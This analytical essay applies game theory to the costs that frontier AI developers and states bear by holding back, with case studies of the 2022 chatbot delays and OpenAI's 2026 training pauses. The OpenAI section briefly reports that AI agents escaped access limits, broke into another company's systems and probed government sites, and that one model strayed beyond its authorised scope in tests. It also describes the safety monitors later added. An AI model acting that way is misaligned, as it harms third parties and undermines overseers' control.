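# What unilateral restraint costs a frontier AI developer or state

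## What is being estimated, and why it matters for racing

Unilateral restraint in artificial intelligence (AI) means pausing, slowing or withholding AI work while rivals continue theirs. The actor may be a frontier developer, one of the handful of companies that train the most capable models, or a state that sets the pace for every company on its territory. Either one loses something by holding back, and the size of that loss matters for whether to race at all. An actor that would lose little by waiting, even if it misjudged its rival, has much less reason to race.

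The actor usually has to choose before it knows what its rival will do. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes safety decisions that the company makes "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". One example is a pause in training and evaluation in September 2026, which came "at a real competitive cost". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the rival developer Anthropic, writes that his company has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead. He wants the field to slow down but considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His position implies a rough estimate that the loss is bearable for a modest delay but too large for a halt. Both companies are describing their own sacrifices,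 and a company has reasons to make a sacrifice look large to the public and small to its investors.

### The payoff table

Game theorists set out this kind of choice in a table with two players and two options each. The entries below are the payoffs to one player, "the actor".

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The actor holds back | R | S |
| The actor races | T | P |

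The letters come from work on the prisoner's dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses the customary names: R is the reward, S the sucker's payoff, T the temptation and P the punishment. Each letter stands for the combined value of everything the actor cares about in that outcome, including revenue, security, influence and, for some actors, the odds of surviving the technology.

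The order of the four payoffs determines which game the two actors are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. Each does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get P, although both would have preferred R. Trust does not help, because an actor certain of its rival's restraint would still race.

In a stag hunt, R is larger than T, P is larger than S, and R is larger than P. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can bring down a stag only together. Either can leave to catch a hare alone, and the one who stays then goes hungry. Each wants to do what the other does, and both prefer the stag. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that choose between racing and pausing, with a chance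 of catastrophe added. In one region of their results, which they name "Trust", both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race but fear pausing while the other races to victory.

A less familiar ordering is Deadlock, T > P > R > S, in which both players are better off racing together than holding back together. A single round of the game in *Falling Behind* has this form, with T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Nobody in a Deadlock wants a joint pause, so the cost of a lone one hardly matters. (In that game the picture changes once the risk of disaster builds up over many rounds.)

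Researchers disagree about which ordering fits AI. One answer is in the title of a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find the same structure in the argument for racing, which they then dispute. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. The disagreement depends largely on whether R is larger than T, meaning that an actor would rather stop than race if its rival had really stopped. An actor that expects to build the technology safely and keep most of the benefit would probably still race, while one that fears the technology no matter who builds it probably would not. If R is smaller than T and P is larger than S, racing is the better choice however small the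 loss from restraint is, so what follows applies only to actors for whom R is larger than T.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on anything but the order of the numbers in their payoff tables. The order is enough to identify which game is being played. But in a stag hunt, an actor that is unsure what its rival will do also needs to know how far apart the payoffs are, because those differences determine how confident it must be that the rival will cooperate before cooperating is the better choice.

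### How sure of the rival an actor has to be

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), proposed two criteria for choosing between stable outcomes. An outcome is payoff dominant if it gives every player more than the other stable outcome does. In a stag hunt, mutual restraint is payoff dominant by definition. Risk dominance concerns how safe a choice is if a player guesses wrong about what the rival will do. In a symmetric game with two players, the risk-dominant choice is the one with the higher average payoff when the rival is equally likely to choose either option. The two criteria often favor different outcomes in a stag hunt.

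Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. An actor that holds back expects qR + (1 − q)S, and an actor that races expects qT + (1 − q)P. Subtracting the second from the first gives the net benefit of restraint:

$$q(R - T) - (1 - q)(P - S)$$

So restraint is a bet. With probability q the actor gains R − T, the amount by which a shared pause beats racing against a rival that has stopped. With probability 1 − q it loses P − S, the amount by which racing beats restraint when the rival races. Setting the expression to zero gives the break-even belief, the probability of rival restraint at which the two choices are equally good:

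$$q = \frac{P - S}{(P - S) + (R - T)}$$

The actor should hold back if q is above that value and race if q is below it. Restraint is risk dominant if it is the better choice when q is one half, which is true only when P − S is smaller than R − T, or equivalently when the break-even belief is under 50%.

Take R = 10, T = 7 and P = 4, and let only S vary. The units are arbitrary.

| | S = 3 | S = −5 |
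|---|---|---|
| Loss if the rival races (P − S) | 1 | 9 |
| Gain if the rival holds back (R − T) | 3 | 3 |
| Break-even belief | 25% | 75% |
| Expected payoff of restraint at even odds | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Expected payoff of racing at even odds | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Both columns are stag hunts in which each player gets 10 from a joint pause and 4 from a joint race. They differ only in S, the payoff to an actor that holds back alone. If S = 3, holding back can be the better choice even when the actor thinks its rival is more likely to race than not, but if S = −5, the actor needs to be three-quarters sure that its rival will also hold back. In the second case, an actor with no idea what its rival will do should race.

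The break-even odds of rival restraint are the loss divided by the gain, which gives 1 to 3 in the first column and 9 to 3 in the second. Halving the loss in the second column, from 9 to 4.5, lowers the break-even belief only from 75% to 60%, so an actor that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back should still race. A small loss doesn't guarantee restraint either. An actor that gives its rival a 10% chance of holding back should race even when S = 3, and the loss would have to fall below a third of a unit before restraint made sense.

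Risk dominance is a standard for choosing under uncertainty, but it predicts behaviour with mixed success. Harsanyi and Selten originally gave payoff dominance priority over it, and Harsanyi reversed that in 1995. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports an experiment on a two-by-two game with two stable outcomes, one of which was both payoff dominant and risk dominant. Only half the subjects chose the strategy that leads to that outcome. If people miss an outcome that both criteria favour, a low cost of restraint can make holding back reasonable without making it likely.

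Real rivals are also rarely symmetric. A leader with a lead of several months and a follower short of money can have different losses, so each has its own break-even belief. Harsanyi and Selten's general test compares the product of the two players' losses with the product of their gains. If one player faces S = 3 and the other S = −5, the product of losses is 1 × 9 and the product of gains is 3 × 3, which is a tie. The vulnerable player's large loss can therefore offset the secure player's small one, so a secure player that wants restraint has an interest in lowering its rival's loss as well as its own.

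*To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of an AI race, extends the risk-dominance condition to any number of teams by summing what each strategy earns across every possible split of the group. With two teams, this means comparing R + S with T + P, the same test as above. With more than two, competing theories of how players select an outcome generally give different answers, so the 50% line is a less reliable guide for an industry with five or six serious developers.

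### Why the loss is P minus S

Once its rival is racing, an actor can only get S by holding back or P by racing too, so the loss from its own restraint is P − S. In the example, that loss is 1 in one case and 9 in the other. It may seem more natural to compare S with R, the outcome both sides wanted, which would make the losses 7 and 15. The extra 6 in each case is R − P, the harm the actor suffers because its rival races, and the actor cannot undo that harm by racing too.

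People who argue about this in public often leave out P. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That claim is about S, and it may be correct. But a low S is a reason to race only if it is worse than P, what the United States would get if both countries raced, and a race between them has its own dangers. Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions that usually motivate a race: superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and states put survival first. They argue that the same assumptions make a race dangerous, because it would raise the risks of great power conflict, of losing control of the systems and of undermining liberal democracy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that when speed matters most, developers have less room for caution and societies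 have less time to adapt.

Dangers like these lower P, but they shrink the loss from restraint only to the extent that the actor's own racing adds to them. If they lower P from 4 to 2 while S stays at −5, the loss falls from 9 to 7 and the break-even belief falls from 75% to 70%. But if the rival, racing alone, would be just as likely to lose control of its system, with the same consequences for everyone, then S also falls by 2 and the loss returns to 9. Someone who argues for restraint because of the risk of catastrophe therefore has to show that a second racer makes the catastrophe more likely or worse.

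If P falls below S, the loss is negative and the actor does better by holding back, even if its rival races. Roussel and colleagues calculate a threshold of this kind for states. An actor that has passed the threshold faces no dilemma, at least as far as its own interest goes.

The table probably understates the case for restraint, because it treats the rival's behaviour as fixed whatever the actor does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the bad case, S = −5, if the rival holds back with probability 70% when the actor visibly does so and 30% when the actor races, restraint yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5 and racing yields 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.9. Restraint then has the higher expected payoff, even though 70% is below the 75% threshold in the simple formula. How much this matters depends on whether rivals can see the restraint and whether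 they respond to it, and neither is obvious in AI.

### What an actor can hold back

A developer can stop or postpone training. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, an August 2026 news report, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) for models that OpenAI meant to deploy. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. This kind of restraint affects the next model, so the developer can keep earning money from products already on sale.

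By contrast, a developer that withholds a finished model can still use it in its own research, so it mostly gives up sales and market position. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page description of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, but gave access only to selected technology partners. The loss can be large. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post about Anthropic, quotes Amodei's estimate that holding Mythos back probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Delaying release may also do little to slow the race. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that it widens the gap between public and internal models, which makes it more likely that capabilities outrun society's ability to understand and react to them.

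A developer can also limit how it uses a new model internally. Tech Trenches describes an Anthropic rule that the company wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable, with an exemption for safety and security work. If AI systems speed up AI research, the delays from such a rule could compound, because each delayed model would also delay the one it helps to build. Tech Trenches also objects that Anthropic alone decides which work counts as safety.

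A government can slow AI development across a whole country. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) defines pacing the frontier as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. If one rule binds every domestic developer equally, none of them has to fall behind the others, though the state may still fall behind foreign rivals. This equal treatment is a large part of why companies ask for such rules. OpenAI wants shared standards so that progress can go on "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage", and Amodei, by Tech Trenches' account, wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. In the table's terms, they want to replace S with R at home, which would leave the payoffs against China unsettled.

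### What an actor can lose, and how to measure it

The most obvious loss from unilateral restraint is falling further behind the frontier. This is measured by the lag between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei comparing a delay of at least six weeks with the usual gaps in the industry. He says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay is half of a three-month gap. An outsider can estimate a lag by noting when two developers' models reach the same score on a common scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks.

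The delay a pause causes is harder to estimate than the lag. It is the gap between the date a model arrived and the date it would have arrived without the pause, and outsiders rarely know the second date. A company that stops a training run for six weeks may end up less than six weeks late if it redirects its staff and computers to other useful work, or more than six weeks late if it misses an opportunity. As Tech Trenches points out about Anthropic's delay, nobody outside the company saw the original schedule.

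The second kind of loss is financial, and includes missed sales, customers who settle with a competitor, and a lower valuation that leaves less capital for the next round of computing. Anthropic's share prospectus, as quoted by Tech Trenches, warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Companies are legally liable for such statements, which gives the warning some weight, but it doesn't measure the loss. One could compare revenue growth before and after the restraint with growth at a similar company that carried on. Share prices react faster but are noisier. Anthropic's rose on the morning its delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

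The final kind of loss is a rival gaining lasting power, which, unlike the other losses, cannot be undone by catching up later. If the leader can use a short lead to dominate its rivals for good, a follower that matches its technology six months later has still lost. Roussel and colleagues represent this with a "winner's advantage" that runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. Nobody can observe that number for AI in advance, so estimates have to rely on how other technological leads turned out, how quickly followers have closed gaps in AI so far, and arguments about what a more capable system would let its owner do.

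The three kinds of loss overlap (a late model also earns less), so adding them up would count some of the loss twice. Losses of time and money can be partly observed. The records of a company that held back show S, but P has to be estimated from actors that raced or from the company's own plans. A loss of lasting power is harder to observe and can outweigh the other two. In the earlier example, S might be 3 if the rival's lead turns out to be temporary and −5 if it turns out to be decisive. If the lead is decisive with probability x, the expected loss is 1 + 8x, which is below the gain of 3 only when x is under one quarter. On these invented numbers, an actor that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back should hold back if it puts the chance of a decisive lead at 20%, and race if it puts the chance at 30%.

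## Anthropic and Google hold back chatbots in 2022

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google and Anthropic already had chatbots that they had kept from the public: Google's LaMDA and an early version of Anthropic's Claude. Both companies have since entered the market, so four years of sales give some idea of what the delay cost them.

### Why each company waited

In December 2022, Google employees asked at a company-wide meeting whether ChatGPT was a "missed opportunity". Chief executive Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI work, replied that the company had similar capabilities but more reputation to lose, according to BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival*. Dean said Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*, which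 relays CNBC's report of the meeting. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* explains that the company worried a chatbot would give wrong answers that sounded right. Gizmodo adds that executives feared such mistakes would make people trust Google's other products less.

Google therefore expected an early launch to damage its own business. An actor with that belief thinks the gap between P and S is small, and may even prefer to wait whatever its rivals do. But Google waited only until February 2023, when it demonstrated Bard, its answer to ChatGPT. The demonstration went badly, and Mollman (2023) describes employees pressing Pichai about the company's plans at another meeting in early March. The poor demonstration gives some support to the original worry about launching too soon, although by then Google was also in a hurry.

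Anthropic finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees, according to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for Time magazine. Amodei kept Claude in internal safety testing because he feared that releasing it would set off a race to build bigger and more dangerous systems. ChatGPT came out about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

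Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive" on a podcast, NDTV reported in February 2026. He said that Anthropic had probably ceded the lead in consumer AI because of it, but he thought the world had probably gained a few months in return. Perrigo writes that the decision likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but shows no calculation. Amodei told him that he suspected it was the right choice but admitted that it was not clear-cut.

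Amodei also compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, because the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes responsible ones. Anthropic's behavior looks more like a stag hunt, because the company held back while nobody else had released a comparable chatbot and, by Amodei's account, felt free to release its own once OpenAI had started the race.

That change of course also limits what we can learn from the case. Anthropic's restraint was unilateral, at least relative to OpenAI, for only the three and a half months between the launches of ChatGPT and Claude, and Anthropic probably spent some of that time on ordinary preparation.

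### What OpenAI gained by going first

OpenAI gained an enormous audience and has kept it. The company missed its internal goal of one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 but had reached one billion by July 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint. In November 2026, it told investors that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies roughly 1.18 billion weekly users.

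The early revenue gap was large too. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, according to its prospectus, as summarised in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). In 2025 its revenue was $4.6 billion, against roughly $13 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic later overtook OpenAI. The table below gives revenue for each period and, in the last two rows, the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

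| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about $13 billion (press report) | $4.6 billion (prospectus) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about $6.7 billion (implied by reported growth) | $11.6 billion (prospectus) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion (unnamed source) | $17.0 billion (amended prospectus) |
| Run rate, end of September 2026 | about $50 billion (press report) | about $71 billion (company) |
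| Latest run rate | about $50 billion, end of November (press report) | about $81 billion, end of October (company) |

OpenAI's revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's in 2025, but Anthropic's was 1.7 times OpenAI's in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic probably passed OpenAI in the spring of 2026. That April, The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* (2026), which is also the source for OpenAI's 2025 revenue, described the gap as nearly closed. OpenAI's commercial lead over Anthropic, measured by total revenue, therefore lasted a little over three years.

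The Anthropic figures are firmer than the OpenAI ones. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) takes the third-quarter figure from a regulatory filing, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* takes the run rates from the company's disclosures. OpenAI's quarterly figure comes from a person familiar with the matter, cited in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes the same figure to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Blake also reports that OpenAI's run rate fell from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of a change in accounting treatment, which makes run rates a poor guide to small differences. Bloomberg notes that the two companies have historically counted revenue differently, so the exact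 ratio between them is uncertain.

### Why customers stay and why they leave

A first mover can keep customers because they get used to its product. Someone with a year of saved conversations in one chatbot has something to lose by switching. Businesses write instructions, tests and software to suit one model, and have to redo some of that work if they switch. A large user base also gives the developer feedback on what people want and where the model fails, which should help it improve the next model.

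These advantages seem to have helped ChatGPT keep its general audience fairly well, but they did little to keep software developers. OpenAI started in a strong position in coding. In autumn 2024 it launched reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering and proved good at writing code. According to the Journal, its researchers trained them to excel at problems from high-school programming competitions. Anthropic released its own reasoning model, Sonnet 3.7, in February 2025 and aimed it at the messier work that businesses do. When OpenAI announced its coding tool, Codex, that May, many engineers found it slow and clunky and chose Anthropic's Claude Code. OpenAI had moved first with chatbots in 2022, but in coding it became the follower and later changed Codex to resemble Claude Code more closely.

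OpenAI's early success may have contributed to this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, staked the company's growth on ChatGPT subscriptions, but tools for developers and their employers turned out to be the larger market. OpenAI also used scarce computing power on products that failed, including the video app Sora. Anthropic had less of a consumer business to protect and could look for customers elsewhere. Singh (2026) recounts in *Anthropic* that a few partners, including the workspace company Notion and the question-and-answer site Quora, already had Claude before its public launch. Their users could try Claude in products they already used, without having to choose a new chatbot.

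Anthropic's customers can leave too. In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which the Journal called an instant hit with developers, and offered business customers volume discounts. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from more than 140% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi blames part of the slowdown on a period when Anthropic's models were weaker in practical use compared with OpenAI's. Most Anthropic customers pay according to use, and some large ones could cut or stop their spending, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The company warns investors that customers may switch to cheaper or open-source models, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026).

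Anthropic's prospectus reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which seems to point the other way. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that for every $100 customers spent a year earlier, the same customers now spend about $900, even after subtracting those who cut back or left. The figure measures growth in spending and is weak evidence of loyalty. If ten customers spend $10 each, five leave, and the other five raise their spending to $180 each, retention is 900% even though half the customers have left. A customer can also spend nine times as much with Anthropic while spending more with OpenAI.

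Some evidence suggests that customers are becoming more dependent on Anthropic. Among its customers worth at least $100,000 a year, more than half used both its developer platform and at least one of its own applications in the third quarter of 2026, up from around 30% at the end of 2025. A customer that relies on several products probably finds it harder to leave, but the share would also rise if customers were just trying new tools. Measuring lock-in would require tracking when individual customers add a second supplier, move work to it and drop the first, because revenue totals don't separate those steps. The Decoder mentions concern about the rate at which ChatGPT subscribers cancel but doesn't give the rate.

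### How much of the early loss lasted

Anthropic's total revenue recovered, but the delay may still have cost it money, since it might have won the coding market even if it had released Claude in 2022. OpenAI's consumer business gives a rough limit on one part of the loss. Blake reports that business customers supplied more than half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which leaves under $5 billion from everyone else. Adding all of that to Anthropic's own $17 billion would have raised its quarterly revenue by at most about 30%, and a 50-person company would probably not have captured the whole market. Anthropic would also have paid to serve hundreds of millions of people who pay nothing, and OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion.

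The loss could also be a lag that never closes. A three-month lag in 2023 would have cost Anthropic perhaps tens of millions of dollars, because its revenue for the entire year was only $41 million. But its revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. If the company were still three months behind where it would otherwise have been, it would now be losing roughly that amount every quarter. A lasting lag would easily account for Perrigo's "billions", which is otherwise hard to reach, at least in revenue.

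The assumption is probably wrong for most of Anthropic's business. Its growth accelerated sharply in 2025 and 2026 with Claude Code and the models behind it, and their timing depended mainly on research and product decisions made long after the first Claude. An earlier launch could still have helped indirectly by attracting money and staff sooner. But Anthropic also benefited from the market and investment boom that ChatGPT created.

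Restraint may also have brought in some business. Perrigo found that many people in AI safety saw the decision to withhold Claude as a sign that Anthropic put safety above money. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credits the company's emphasis on safety with helping it win large corporate customers. The Journal's account gives more weight to the quality of Anthropic's coding tool. Developers quickly returned to OpenAI when it had a better product, which suggests that reputation mattered less than performance.

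The lead that Amodei says he ceded has lasted much longer in consumer AI. Even there, OpenAI's position is less secure than it was, mainly because of competition from Google. ChatGPT's growth slowed abruptly around the end of 2025 as Google's chatbot, by then called Gemini, surged in popularity. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed flat for two months in the autumn of 2026 and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below plan, though the company had also paused some of its AI work that year.

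### Whether others could recover as well

Anthropic is a single case and may be unrepresentative, because a developer that held back in 2022 and then ran out of money would have left no prospectus to study. That concern is reasonable, since Anthropic itself came close to trouble. It had raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in April 2022, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, led the second round, and FTX collapsed nineteen days before ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic then had to raise money as a little-known company whose product the public could not yet use. It raised $450 million in May 2023 and secured a commitment of up to $4 billion from Amazon that September. In a less generous investment market, the same three-month delay might have put it out of business.

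The recovery used less capital than Anthropic's later fundraising suggests. By June 2026 the company had raised $141.1 billion but held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had used only about $9.4 billion in addition to its revenue. Several well-funded rivals could spend that much, but a new company without a large investor probably could not.

Google had advantages that almost no other developer can copy. Its other businesses could fund three years of catching up in chatbots, and it could offer Gemini to people who already used its products. The two recoveries are also not fully independent, since Google invested early in Anthropic. The two cases are better evidence that a well-funded developer can survive a late launch than that a typical one can.

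Both companies also kept developing their models while they delayed release. Anthropic had a finished chatbot when it decided to compete, and by March 2024 its Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable publicly available model. A company that stops training cannot count on catching up this way, because it has no stronger model ready when it returns to the market.

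## OpenAI pauses training in August and September 2026

In August and September 2026, OpenAI twice paused some of the training of its most capable models, which is riskier than withholding a finished chatbot. Both pauses followed incidents in which its AI agents got around limits on their access, in one case breaking into another company's systems. OpenAI says the second pause hurt its competitive position but has not quantified the damage, so outsiders have to look for signs of it in release dates, benchmark scores and sales.

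### What stopped and for how long

| What OpenAI held back | How long |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for deployment | Two weeks, some time between July and 18 August |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Until 1 October, after an incident on 20 September |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved |

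OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), without giving its start or end date. The pause covered some of the training for Astra, which went on sale as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The large run was for future versions of Astra, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), so any harm from delaying it would show up in later products. Other work took longer to resume. In August Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to the news site Forkast, and on 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

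In September, OpenAI first stopped only the training run where the incident happened. It later extended the halt to "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. (Inference means running an existing model.) The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* takes its 11-day figure from OpenAI, which apparently counts from 20 September. But KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, dates the decision to halt development to 25 September. By that date, the wider halt lasted about six days.

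Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost OpenAI more in sales than either training pause, because customers pay for models they can use. Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### OpenAI's account of the cost

In a statement published for OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman attributed "a real competitive cost" to the September pause but gave no figure in money or time. They offered the pause as a reason for shared safety standards, so they had an interest in stressing its cost. OpenAI used stronger words in August, when it wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total then either.

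OpenAI now runs automated monitors over its most capable models when they use tools in training and evaluation. In its August post, it estimates that the monitors need about 20% as much computing power as the activity they watch. A job that used to take 100 units of computing therefore takes 120, and a fixed supply of chips gets through about 17% less work. Over a year, that would be like losing 61 days, compared with 25 days for the two pauses together. This exaggerates the burden, since much of OpenAI's work doesn't need such monitoring and the overhead varies widely between jobs. The monitoring also puts OpenAI at a disadvantage only against rivals that monitor less. Still, the permanent safeguards could easily take up more computing time than OpenAI lost in the pauses it used to introduce them.

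A competitive cost is also narrower than the full loss, P − S, which counts everything the company cares about. Altman said in September that the shift toward safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). If he is right, and would say the same if rivals kept racing, S is higher than P, and OpenAI lost ground to competitors but was not worse off overall. His two statements are compatible, but only the first helps persuade governments that cautious companies need protection.

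### Release dates and benchmark rank

Axios published *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, and Astra came out 27 days later. That was the length of the delay if OpenAI would otherwise have launched the model on 7 August. The delay was probably shorter, because OpenAI was still evaluating Astra during August, but it could have been longer, because the July incident had already interrupted research and the original schedule is not public. Even with the delay, Astra came out about two months after OpenAI's previous major model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

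Rivals kept releasing models. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to 9to5Mac. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 were both available around the time of Astra's launch. During the September halt, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, according to Reuters, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access, according to 9to5Google. These models had been in development well before OpenAI paused, so their release dates show the competition OpenAI faced but don't show what its rivals gained from the pause.

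Astra's scores are mixed. In a launch-day assessment quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, gave Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index. That tied it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and put it five points below Claude Fable 5.1 and also behind Muse Spark 1.3. On ExploitGym, a test of cyberattack skill, Astra scored 42.4% to Sol's 30.3%. Epoch AI gave it 167 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the highest score up to then. Astra probably tied with Sol on one broad index and set a record on the other because the two indexes measure different things. Two lost weeks of reinforcement learning are unlikely to explain the difference.

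Even a clear fall in rank would be weak evidence that the pause set OpenAI back, because the lead changes often. By Epoch's count, the top ECI place changed hands 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. All of those changes came before OpenAI first paused development over safety concerns, which happened that summer according to Fortune (2026). At the earlier rate, the top place would change hands once or twice between the July incident and 1 October whether or not OpenAI paused.

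An 11-day halt is also less than a quarter of the median stay. Detecting its effect would require showing that OpenAI fell clearly further behind, or took clearly longer to return, than it usually does after losing the lead. One or two releases after the halt are too few for that comparison.

### Sales, users and investors

OpenAI's revenue rose by roughly half between the second and third quarters of 2026, even though most of the time lost to the two pauses fell in the third quarter. ChatGPT's weekly audience also grew between July and November. Neither increase rules out a loss from the pauses, because any loss should begin only when the delayed model would otherwise have gone on sale.

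OpenAI's flat annualized revenue in October and November fits that timing better, since the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Anthropic's run rate grew by 14% that month. If releasing the model would have let OpenAI grow at the same pace, its run rate of about $50 billion would have been $7 billion higher by the end of October, or nearly $600 million a month. That estimate is probably too high for October, because the two companies have different customers and OpenAI was also losing ground to Google among consumers. But the monthly loss would grow if the gap kept widening.

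OpenAI was also short of computing power, which limited how much it could earn from a better model and therefore how much it lost by delaying one. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The September training pause might have helped OpenAI a little financially if it could move chips from internal research to paying customers.

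The effect on investors is harder to judge. OpenAI had confidentially filed for a stock market listing in June, but Altman later ruled one out for 2026, citing safety as the priority, according to Dnews' *OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic went ahead with its own listing and reached public investors first. But OpenAI's heavy losses gave it other reasons to wait, and private investors remained interested. Blake reported a valuation near $1.4 trillion.

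Some startup customers also worried about what would come next after Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to slow down, according to Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*. A startup that wanted a supplier with no such pledge would have had to leave both companies, so this concern gave Anthropic no obvious advantage over OpenAI.

### Why the effect of the pauses is hard to isolate

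OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra between the two pauses, so any comparison of the company before August and after September includes the gains from Astra along with the losses from the pauses. A flagship launch probably affects sales far more than two weeks of missed training. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 specialised chips.

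Much other work probably also continued. In its August announcement, OpenAI discussed reinforcement learning and did not mention halting pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The September halt was broader, but when it ended, OpenAI mentioned resuming only reinforcement learning and internal inference, so pretraining may have continued then too. The number of experiments per researcher reached its highest recorded level in mid-August, according to Fortune (2026), and by then the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI agents' work a day, by OpenAI's figures. If that work was useful, the pause delayed research by less than two weeks. But a count of experiments does not measure their value, and it could have risen because researchers ran many small tests while the largest run was on hold.

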